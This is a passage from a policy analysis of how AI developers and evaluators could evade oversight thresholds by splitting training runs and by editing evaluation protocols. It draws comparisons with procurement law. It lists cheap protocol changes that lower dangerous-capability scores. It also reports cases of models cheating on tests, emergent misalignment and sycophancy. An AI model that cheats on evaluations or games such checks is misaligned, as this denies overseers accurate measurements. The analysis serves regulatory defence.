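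*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) adds a further check. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This review partly works as a cumulative rule, because if a team makes eight small changes during research, the reviewers see a model that contains all eight. But the review comes at the end of the stage, and the Hugging Face incident happened during testing.

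OpenAI's closest equivalent to an authorised baseline is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU law. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use. It records why the risk is acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A change that meets one of those conditions would undermine the approval, whatever its cost and however many steps it was split into. However, the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has already released, so it has little effect on a run still in progress. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source with little detail, adds that OpenAI has committed to the six-monthly reviews of model reports that EU rules call for.

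Outsiders have also begun to examine the runs. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR, will carry out two assessments focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors can get access to intermediate model versions, training data and the researchers responsible, which should let them notice changes that were not in the original plan. The reported terms do not include the power to stop a run.

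### From compute multiples to judgement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all once had numerical triggers for retesting a model. The table gives their terms as commonly reported. All three revise their policies often, so the wording needs checking against the current versions.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Tests before deployment and a review before each new stage (2026) |
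| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2023), later six months (2024) | Regular risk reports covering its models (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | A new assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better (2025) |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer get the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double. Anthropic's 2024 version used two cumulative tests. The company compared a model with the last one that had received a full assessment, and checked whether six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since then.

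These triggers were too coarse to control changes within a single run. The eight increases of 9% in the earlier example multiply compute by 1.99, which is below all three multiples, even OpenAI's. The companies designed the multiples to detect a new generation of model.

A much smaller threshold in effective compute would be crossed frequently. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a developer that kept up with the field would gain 10% in effective compute in about a month, and reach a fourfold increase in about 15 months, without planning to use any more raw compute. At the higher rate, these increases would take about nine days and four months. A 10% limit in effective compute would therefore require applications from developers that had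 only kept their software up to date, while a limit in raw compute would miss the improvement altogether.

The newer arrangements can respond to changes that take little compute, which a multiple would miss, but they are harder to check. An auditor with access to the records could verify a fourfold rise more easily than whether a new capability is "meaningful". Because Anthropic's periodic reports appear to come out every three to six months, a large change could go unexamined until the next one is due.

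Developers can also slow down when no formal trigger requires it. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

### Cheap training with large effects

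Three well-known cases from 2025 show that the cost of a change can be a poor predictor of its effect. The figures are those commonly reported, and anyone using them to set a threshold should check the original publications.

The first is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason through problems step by step. DeepSeek started from its own V3 base model, which had taken about 2.8 million chip hours to train, worth roughly $5.6 million at rental prices. It then used reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The company reported that this stage, including some data preparation, took about 147,000 chip hours, worth $294,000. R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved from about 16% to more than 70% accuracy on a US mathematics competition.

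The extra stage cost about 5% as much as the base model's training. That would fall under a 10% limit, even a cumulative one, and is far below the EU's one-third rule. Both cost figures leave out failed experiments and staff, so the true ratio could differ, but it would have to be about twice as high to reach 10%. The case shows that a developer can make a very large and easily measured change in ability within a limit that sounds strict, though it does not show that R1 was dangerous.

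The second case is about behaviour. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of which praised AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in other models.

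The training used very little data and compute. If the examples averaged a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process), the dataset held about two million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about seven million times as many. Any compute threshold low enough to catch such a small change would also hold up ordinary work.

One of the experiment's controls suggests that a list of forbidden kinds of data would also work poorly. The researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on that version showed almost no misalignment. A reviewer who flagged all insecure code would have stopped both datasets, and one who judged by size would have allowed both. Testing the models after training would have distinguished them, provided the tests included questions unrelated to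 programming.

The third case involved ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

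OpenAI had tested the combined update, and the automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. A running total of compute would not have detected this kind of accumulation, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute the update used. Comparing the whole update with the previous approved version was the right procedure, but the comparison should have included sycophancy.

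These cases are famous because they are surprising. Most fine-tuning has no such effect, and the tens of thousands of modified Llama models have not led to a comparable number of such incidents. Developers can therefore still use cost as a first filter, but every modified version needs at least a short, broad set of behavioural tests before people use it.

### Proposals for outside approval

To approve a training run, a regulator would first need a description of it. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) lists what companies could disclose before a run, including its dates, expected compute, datasets, expected capability and the plan for monitoring risks during training. He proposes sharing this information publicly or with governments, without an approval step, but the list would also serve as an authorised baseline. He points out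 that the entries can be checked against one another, because the length of a run, its compute and the amount of data should together roughly predict the model's capability. A developer that reported a 9% rise in compute but kept its old capability forecast would need to explain why the forecast had not changed.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licensing system for the UK in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The two limits are reasonably consistent, since a single data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, including modifications that enhance its capabilities. Applications "with no significant capability upgrades"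 would receive automatic approval.

Automatic approval would therefore cover changes to applications but not extensions of a training run. But ControlAI does not say whether successive runs count together towards 10²⁵, or which version is the baseline when a company modifies an application for the second time. If the baseline moves with each modification, a series of insignificant upgrades could all pass automatically. As a partial safeguard, the proposal would ban certain capabilities, such as escaping into outside systems, even in models below the compute thresholds.

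DeepSeek-R1 would probably not have needed a training licence. Its base model, V3, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning added about 5% in chip hours, which leaves the total at roughly a third of the licensing limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, proposes a much stricter approach. Its draft international agreement, as Barnett describes it, would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, with no option to apply for approval, and would concentrate large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Barnett argues for acting before training because it may be impossible to prove afterwards that every copy of a dangerous model is gone, and because a model that took tens of thousands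 of chips to train can run on a few.

The draft reportedly sets separate limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for training as a whole and 10²³ FLOP for training applied to an existing model. The lower limit addresses training stages that use little compute but have large effects. Its effectiveness depends on whether successive rounds count together. If they don't, a developer could start with a model trained at 9×10²³ FLOP and give it three further rounds of 0.9×10²³ each. Each round would be legal, but the total would be 11.7×10²³, above the main limit. A cumulative rule would stop the developer at the second round. Barnett describes the ban in terms of individual runs and gives no rule for adding them together, so the agreement would need to specify whether they accumulate.

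Researchers think a developer could, at extra cost, spread one run over several sites that are each too small to require reporting. A rule that counts compute by site therefore also needs to count it by model or by developer.

In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. These include insufficient controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models, and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. The report's summary suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, but proposes no compute threshold and no method for adding runs together. Splitting a run would not avoid such a duty, because the duty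 would have no size limit. However, like the power to call in small mergers, it would leave developers unsure which changes are exempt.

OpenAI now wants outside rules as well. On 1 December, InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. A series of such levels would avoid the weakness of California's single total, which a model can cross only once. It would also be hard to defeat by splitting, because a developer would have to make its case at the same point whether it approached a level in one step or in 80.

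Choosing a measure is difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, a restatement of the test loss that Pistillo and Villalobos used, combined with other evaluations. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. A scheme that relied mainly on perplexity could miss much of what DeepSeek gained from reinforcement learning, which is also the kind of training that OpenAI held back in August.

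## Changes to safety evaluation protocols

A rule that relies on test results, such as OpenAI's proposed series of capability levels, can fail even if every developer reports its results honestly. The results depend on the evaluation protocol as well as the model, and a protocol is far easier to change than a training run. Someone can rewrite a scoring rule in an afternoon, which can multiply a model's score or halve it.

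A low score is a pass on a test for a dangerous ability, whereas developers want high scores on most other tests. A developer who wants to pass therefore gains from any change that makes the model look weaker.

| Part of the protocol | A change that costs almost nothing | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Drop the tasks that are publicly available | Removes tasks the model may have seen, or the ones it does best |
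| Tools and scaffolding | Delete the model's earlier reasoning after each step | The model has to work out the problem again every time |
| Attempts | Report the average of ten attempts instead of the best | A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts scores 5% instead of about 40% |
| Model checkpoint | Test a version saved before training finished | Misses whatever the last weeks of training added |
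| Scoring | Count cheating as failure instead of success | Lowers the score of a model that cheats often |
| Pass mark | Raise the permitted score from 50% to 55% | A model at 52% passes without any change in its score |

Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one moment in training. The choice of checkpoint caused a public dispute in 2025, when critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

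Test results also depend on how much compute a model may use during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Three cases from 2026 show how large these effects can be. The evaluators disclosed their choices in all three, and nothing suggests they were evading a rule.

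### One model with three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) reported three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. As METR (2026) explained in March, the test has about 230 tasks, the shortest of which would take a skilled person one second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model usually gets eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that relates success rate to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

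METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
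| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, the model would have passed under the standard rule and failed under the other two.

Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

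METR already had a standard rule, so it did not have to choose one after seeing the result each would give. It also published the alternatives. With neither the standard rule nor the alternatives, readers could not have told whether METR had chosen a rule because it gave a convenient result of 11.3 hours.

### A correction to METR's curve

The second case involves no change to the tasks, the models or the attempts. METR models the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task as

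p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of β. This made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. METR concluded that the penalty was a mistake and removed its effect, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less. METR published a comparison of the old and new values for all the models.

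METR then tried other choices an evaluator could reasonably have made. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model at the time, the corrected time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Also adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths reduced it to 5 hours 20 minutes, although METR regards the size of that adjustment as very uncertain. Together, these two choices would have cut the result by 55%. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its published confidence intervals, but those intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so a protocol change can alter the result substantially and still stay within them.

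In one check, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the scores had improved. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve that relates success to task length, and removing them made it steeper. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, nearly doubled to over two hours. A change threshold for this test would have to specify which time horizon it applies to, because the same edit can lower one and raise the other.

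### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. It measures general ability, not safety, but safety evaluators also have to choose a harness.

OpenAI noticed in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two features that the company's own products use. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised long records instead of cutting them. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

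ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, found a similar gap with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which allows context-management features like the two above. Those scores came from different reasoning settings. At maximum reasoning, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

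The better result also cost less ($18,817 against $26,098), so under a threshold based on cost, the switch would have counted as a saving. If a score above 80% had counted as dangerous, Astra would have been rated dangerous with only one of the two harnesses.

The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the model. The Provider Adapter seems more relevant for testing dangerous abilities, since an attacker would not choose the weaker setup.

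ARC Prize labelled both results clearly, but reports often omitted the labels. TNW found that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

### Measuring a protocol change

A regulator can measure a protocol change by running the old and new versions on the same models and comparing the scores. The difference in scores is a common unit for different kinds of protocol change, such as a shorter time limit and a stricter grader. Changes to training, such as a new dataset and a new tool, have no common unit.

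The evaluator would pick several reference models and keep them unchanged. It would run both versions of the protocol on each model and record how far the score moved and whether the model went from pass to fail or the reverse. Recording these reversals matters because a 2% change in score can reverse the decision for a model close to the pass mark, while a 30% change may not reverse any decisions.

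The reference models need to include strong ones. METR's March correction had its largest effect on recent models, so a comparison using only older ones would have made it look minor. The reference models' scores also need room to both rise and fall. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so no change to the harness could have lowered its score noticeably.

Even a good set of reference models can understate the effect of a protocol change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its predecessors, so a new rule for scoring cheating would have affected their results less than Sol's. The evaluator should therefore also run both versions of the protocol on the new model, at least when the change concerns behaviour that older models rarely show.

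The cost depends on which part of the protocol changed. If only the scoring rule is new, the evaluator can usually rescore stored attempts, which is nearly free. A new harness requires fresh runs. At ARC Prize's prices for maximum reasoning, testing Astra with both harnesses cost about $43,000, so testing five reference models at that price would cost about $217,000. That is a lot for a non-profit, but only about 0.2% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Access may be a bigger problem, because developers withdraw old models from service. The evaluator would need a right to keep using them or would have to rely on models with public weights.

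Random variation limits how small a change the comparison can detect. Suppose a test has 228 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of 1,824 attempts, and a model succeeds about half the time. Even on the generous assumption that every attempt is independent, the difference between two such runs has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5/1,824), or about 3.2 percentage points. Changes smaller than that will often go undetected in a single comparison.

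### Ten changes of four per cent

Suppose a regulator approves a test of hacking ability and treats a score of 50% or more as a fail. The evaluator may change the protocol without asking the regulator if the change moves a reference model's score by less than 5%. This limit applies to each change separately, and each change resets the baseline. One reference model scores 60% under the approved protocol.

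The evaluator then makes ten changes, each of which lowers the score by 4% of its current value. The evaluator might shorten the time limit, remove a tool, tighten the grader and replace a few tasks that have leaked onto the internet. Each change could have an honest reason. Together they lower the reference model's score from 60% to 39.9%, which is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the original.

The model passes after the fifth change to the protocol, when its score drops from 51.0% to 48.9%, although the model itself has not changed. A new model with the same abilities would also pass, and a developer could release it without the safeguards that the original protocol would have required.

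A cumulative rule with the same 5% limit requires approval at the second change, when the total reaches 7.8%. A rule requiring approval for any change that reverses a decision, whatever its size, would stop the fifth change, but only because this reference model happened to start near the pass mark. If the reference models had scored 20% and 90%, this second rule would have allowed all ten changes.

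A safety margin delays the problem. One developer's framework applies margins that depend on how uncertain the results are, according to a comparison of versions that METR (2025) posted. If the regulator in the example lowered its limit by a fifth, a model would have to score below 40% to pass, and the reference model would pass at the tenth change instead of the fifth.

As with small increases in training compute, no single change is large enough to distinguish from noise. The first lowers the score by 2.4 points, which is less than the margin of error for a test of the size described above, but all ten together lower it by 20 points.

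Adding up net changes in score can miss changes that offset each other. An evaluator could remove the hardest tasks, which raises the score, and take away a tool, which lowers it. If the two effects cancel out on the reference models, the total is zero, yet the new test measures something different and may give the next model a quite different score than the old test would have. Adding up the absolute sizes of the changes avoids this problem, as does comparing results task by task.

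### Who may change a test after seeing the results

An evaluator who knows the results can, even without meaning to, choose the protocol change that produces the answer they want. Clinical trials have detailed rules about this. AI evaluations appear to have no binding equivalent, and the closest substitutes are the habits and policies of individual organisations.

The UK government's testing institute, AISI, aims to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and is not seeking to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. The practices it helps to develop could later inform formal standards. An international network of government institutes that includes AISI completed its first best-practice guidance in July, according to AISI (2026).

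METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published their own safety policies. The policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, so test results help to decide which safeguards a model gets. Anyone relying on such a policy would need to check whether it lets the company change a test once it has the results, and who has to agree to the change.

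The evaluator ARC Prize has a public testing policy that addresses some of the same issues. A panel of three outside academics reviews the policy and the scoring method, but not individual results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab, such as shares or a pending job, take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize discloses any tools it gives a model, labels the harness, and uses a single run instead of averaging several. It also tells developers not to use its tests to improve a model step by step.

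The policy does not specify who may change the protocol after a result is known. ARC Prize may at any time change its criteria for choosing which models to test, with input from the panel and the board. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize does not seem to have kept to this limit. All twelve Astra results it published cost more, and the cheapest cost $17,332. An exception may explain this.

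ARC Prize's treatment of the two harnesses is a better example. In July, OpenAI publicly criticised the official harness, on which its model had scored badly. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from a second harness with the kind of features OpenAI wanted. Evaluators should be careful when a company with an interest in the outcome argues for a change after seeing the results. ARC Prize kept the Standard harness and committed to reporting both results from then on, so the new figure did not replace the less flattering one.

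METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly lists version 1.0 and the current version 1.1 separately, and links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can recalculate a result under another rule. However, the March correction appears to have gone into version 1.1 without a new version number. Readers who see a figure labelled "1.1" therefore also need its date, because a figure from before the correction may be up to 25% too high (if the correction cut a figure by 20%, the old figure was 1.25 times the new one).

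Disclosure also depends on who controls publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. An evaluator under such an agreement may be unable to keep a promise to publish both versions of a result.

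OpenAI's launch of Astra shows how confusing unexplained changes can be. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five published metrics after the launch, TNW reported. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics test score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some edits favoured competitors. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

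As a sensible minimum, the evaluator could date and publish the safety test protocol before testing, then report the result under that version even if the protocol later changes. A ban on all changes after the results would be too strict, because it would have forced METR to keep a known mistake. If the evaluator finds an error, it would publish the corrected result next to the original and recalculate earlier models' results in the same way. Someone outside the developer would decide which of the two results counts.

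Some changes can't wait for this procedure. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. Those changes were clearly justified, but an agent with less internet access might score lower. An evaluator should be able to make such a change at once and measure its effect on the scores afterwards.

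### Why protocols cannot stay frozen

AI tests go out of date quickly, so the simplest defence against splitting, forbidding all changes to a protocol, would soon leave evaluators with outdated tests. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to the limit of what it could measure. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise presents its account of testing practice as a snapshot because the science is moving so fast.

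Scores on a saturated test are no longer informative. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, including no reasoning. With the harder Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the effect of the settings was visible only there.

Old tests can also leak. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to developers' systems to test their models, and accepts that some may leak despite agreements not to keep the data. Partly for this reason, it releases a new generation of the benchmark about once a year. If a regulator insisted on the original tasks, the results would eventually reflect whether the model had seen them before.

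Evaluators can deal with this by running the old and new versions side by side for a time. METR's January update, for example, gives results for Claude Opus 4.5 under both suites. The upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the central estimate under the old suite and 2.3 times under the new one, so the added tasks made the result considerably more precise. The new suite had weaknesses too, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

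While the old and new versions of a test overlap, the regulator could require a model to pass both. The developer would then gain nothing from an easier new test until the old one expired, and the regulator would have several months of results to compare before agreeing to drop the old one. The overlap has to start before the old test saturates, because comparing the two versions isn't useful when models get nearly everything right on one of them.

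Even with overlaps, the baseline can move if the evaluator compares each version only with the one before it, and ten small differences can again add up to a third of the score. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep a fixed group of secret tasks in every version and rerun the first approved protocol on the reference models from time to time.

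## Public contracts: purchases and amendments kept below a limit

Public bodies have dealt with splitting for much longer than AI regulators have, and economists can look for it in their purchasing records. A public body usually has to hold an open competition for a purchase above a set value but has more freedom below it. Similar limits apply to changes in a contract it has already signed.

In an open competition any firm can bid, which makes favouritism harder. But the process is slow, and the buyer has to consider every bid, including those from firms that have let it down before. Below the threshold, officials can award contracts directly to firms they trust, or to firms that have bribed them. Palguta (2016) cites a European Commission estimate from 2011 that contracts below the threshold made up 40% of the value of European public construction.

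The officials who would benefit from the simpler procedure often estimate the value of the purchase themselves. An AI developer that classifies its own changes is in much the same position.

### Bans on dividing a purchase

Part 13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids US federal officials from breaking a requirement that exceeds the threshold into several smaller purchases "merely to" use simplified procedures. A defence statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, forbids dividing a purchase "in order to use" those procedures.

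Both bans depend on purpose, like the ban on structuring bank deposits. An office that buys 40 laptops in March and 40 more in June for newly hired staff has broken neither rule, even if the total exceeds the threshold. To prove a violation, an investigator would have to show that the office already knew in March that it needed 80.

The US government rewrote much of the regulation in 2025. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows changes to the section that contained the ban. Anyone relying on the exact wording should check the current version.

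In Europe, the main law is the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Its ban on splitting, in Article 5, appears to depend on a split's effect, not its purpose. Roughly, a buyer may not subdivide a purchase if that would take it outside the directive, unless the buyer has objective reasons. If this summary is right, the buyer has to justify the split, and nobody has to prove what the officials intended.

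### Two ways of counting in Article 72

Article 72 of the directive sets out when a public body may amend a signed contract without a new competition. The signed contract corresponds to the authorised baseline, and a new competition corresponds to a new approval. The article contains both a cumulative rule and a per-change rule, so the two can be compared directly. The last column of the table uses a service contract worth €10 million as an example.

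| Kind of amendment | Limit on value | How successive amendments count | What the contract could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, with no reason needed | Below 10% (15% for building works), and below the directive's own threshold for open competition | Added together, net | Just under €11 million on the percentage alone |
| Necessary extra work that another contractor could not practically do | 50% of the original value | Each one separately | €25 million after three amendments |
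| Need arising from circumstances that a diligent buyer could not foresee | 50% of the original value | Each one separately | €25 million after three amendments |
| Provided for in a clear review clause in the original tender | None | Not added together | No fixed ceiling |

The 50% limit always refers to the original contract price, so three amendments to a €10 million contract can add at most €5 million each, bringing it to €25 million. If the limit applied to the amended price instead, the contract could reach €33.75 million. But this doesn't limit the number of amendments. A fourth could take the contract to €30 million and an eighth to €50 million. The only restraint on their number is the rule that consecutive modifications must not be "aimed at circumventing this Directive".

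The €11 million in the first row is too high in practice, because a small amendment has to stay below both limits. The directive's threshold for most service contracts appears to be between €140,000 and €220,000, depending on the buyer, and the EU revises it every two years. Amendments would reach that threshold first, when the contract's total value is about €10.2 million. For building works the threshold is more than €5 million, so on a €10 million works contract the 15% limit applies first and the total must stay below €11.5 million.

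Combining a percentage limit with a fixed one is worth copying for AI training runs. A 10% limit on a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP lets the developer add almost 5×10²⁵ FLOP, about five times the amount of compute at which the EU presumes a whole model poses systemic risk. A second limit in absolute FLOP would stop the allowance from growing with the run.

The article probably counts the two kinds of amendment differently because the buyer has to show different things for each. The buyer needs no reason for a small amendment, so without a running total hardly anything would restrain it. For a 50% amendment, the buyer needs a reason each time and must publish a notice in the EU's Official Journal, where rival firms can see it. A running total for 50% amendments could also do harm. If a flood in the first year of a building project used up the allowance, the buyer could not pay the same contractor to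 deal with contaminated soil in the third.

Still, amendments that are each justified can add up to an unreasonable total. Suppose a hospital buys a records system for €10 million and later needs a module for its laboratory, then one for its pharmacy, then one for billing. Only the original supplier can make them work with the existing system, so the hospital can truthfully give the same reason three times. The three amendments bring the contract to €25 million, but nobody intended to avoid a competition, so the ban on circumvention probably doesn't apply.

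The small-amendment rule also has a weakness, because it uses the net total, which lets reductions offset increases. A buyer could remove €900,000 of staff training from the contract and add €900,000 of software, and the net total would be zero. Offsetting edits to an evaluation protocol can hide a change in the same way. The directive partly addresses this by also barring small amendments that alter the overall nature of the contract.

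The review clauses in the last row work like a pre-approved change plan. The original tender must describe the possible changes, and the conditions for making them, in "clear, precise and unequivocal" terms. At least on paper, this addresses CERRE's worry about broad plans under the AI Act.

Finally, a buyer may make any amendment that is not "substantial", whatever its value. One test is whether the new terms would have let in other bidders or led to a different winner if they had been in the original tender. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether it might have decided differently if the developer had included a change to a training run in its first application. To answer that, the regulator would need a record of why it approved the original application.

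### Bunching in Czech contracts

Without a threshold, the number of contracts should fall fairly smoothly as their value rises. If a threshold leads officials to keep purchases below it, a spike appears just below the threshold and often a gap just above. Economists call the spike bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the contracts further away, extend the curve through the region near the threshold, and count how many more contracts the spike contains than the curve implies.

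*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examines a Czech reform unusually well suited to this method. Until July 2006, public bodies had to let any firm compete for the contracts studied. The reform let them instead invite five or more firms of their choice if they estimated the contract's value below a new threshold, set at 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. The estimate was not binding, and firms could bid above it. The data covered more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion.

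| | Construction | Services | Goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra contracts just below the threshold, against a smooth curve | 581 | 501 | 282 |
| Increase after the reform in contracts within 250,000 koruna of the threshold | 156% | 182% | 113% |
| Increase in the share going to anonymously owned firms just below the threshold | About 3 percentage points | About 1 point | None detected |

The first row adds up to 1,364 contracts, or 11% of all those that used the new procedure. Palguta and Pertold describe the construction spike as 935% of the normal height of the distribution. This percentage compares the extra contracts, which are spread over three bars of the chart, with the number expected in one bar. Those three bars therefore held about four times as many contracts as the curve predicted, not ten times.

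That percentage also depends heavily on how wide the bars are. For construction, it ranges from 553% to 1,160% across the widths in Palguta and Pertold's online appendix. The number of extra construction contracts varies less, from 570 to 684 in all the versions they tried.

A smooth curve is a questionable comparison because officials like round numbers such as 20 million. Palguta and Pertold therefore prefer the second row of the table, which compares the period after the reform with the period before it. Officials rounded in both periods, so rounding cannot explain the increase. The timing supports the same conclusion. There was no clear spike in 2005, and the one that later appeared in construction stayed at exactly 20 million koruna until 2010 instead of rising with building costs.

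Contracts for construction and services bunched below the limit more strongly than contracts for goods. They suggest that an official can more easily set a low estimate for a consultancy project or a building than for computers with a list price. A change to a training run is probably more like the building, because compute can be counted but the expected effect of a new dataset is a matter of opinion.

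### Anonymously owned firms

Czech law let some companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, with no register of owners. An official could secretly own part of such a company and award it a contract. After the reform, these firms' share of construction contracts just below the threshold rose by 3 percentage points, roughly tripling. That implies a rise from about 1.5% to about 4.5%, so the great majority of contracts in the spike still went to firms with traceable owners.

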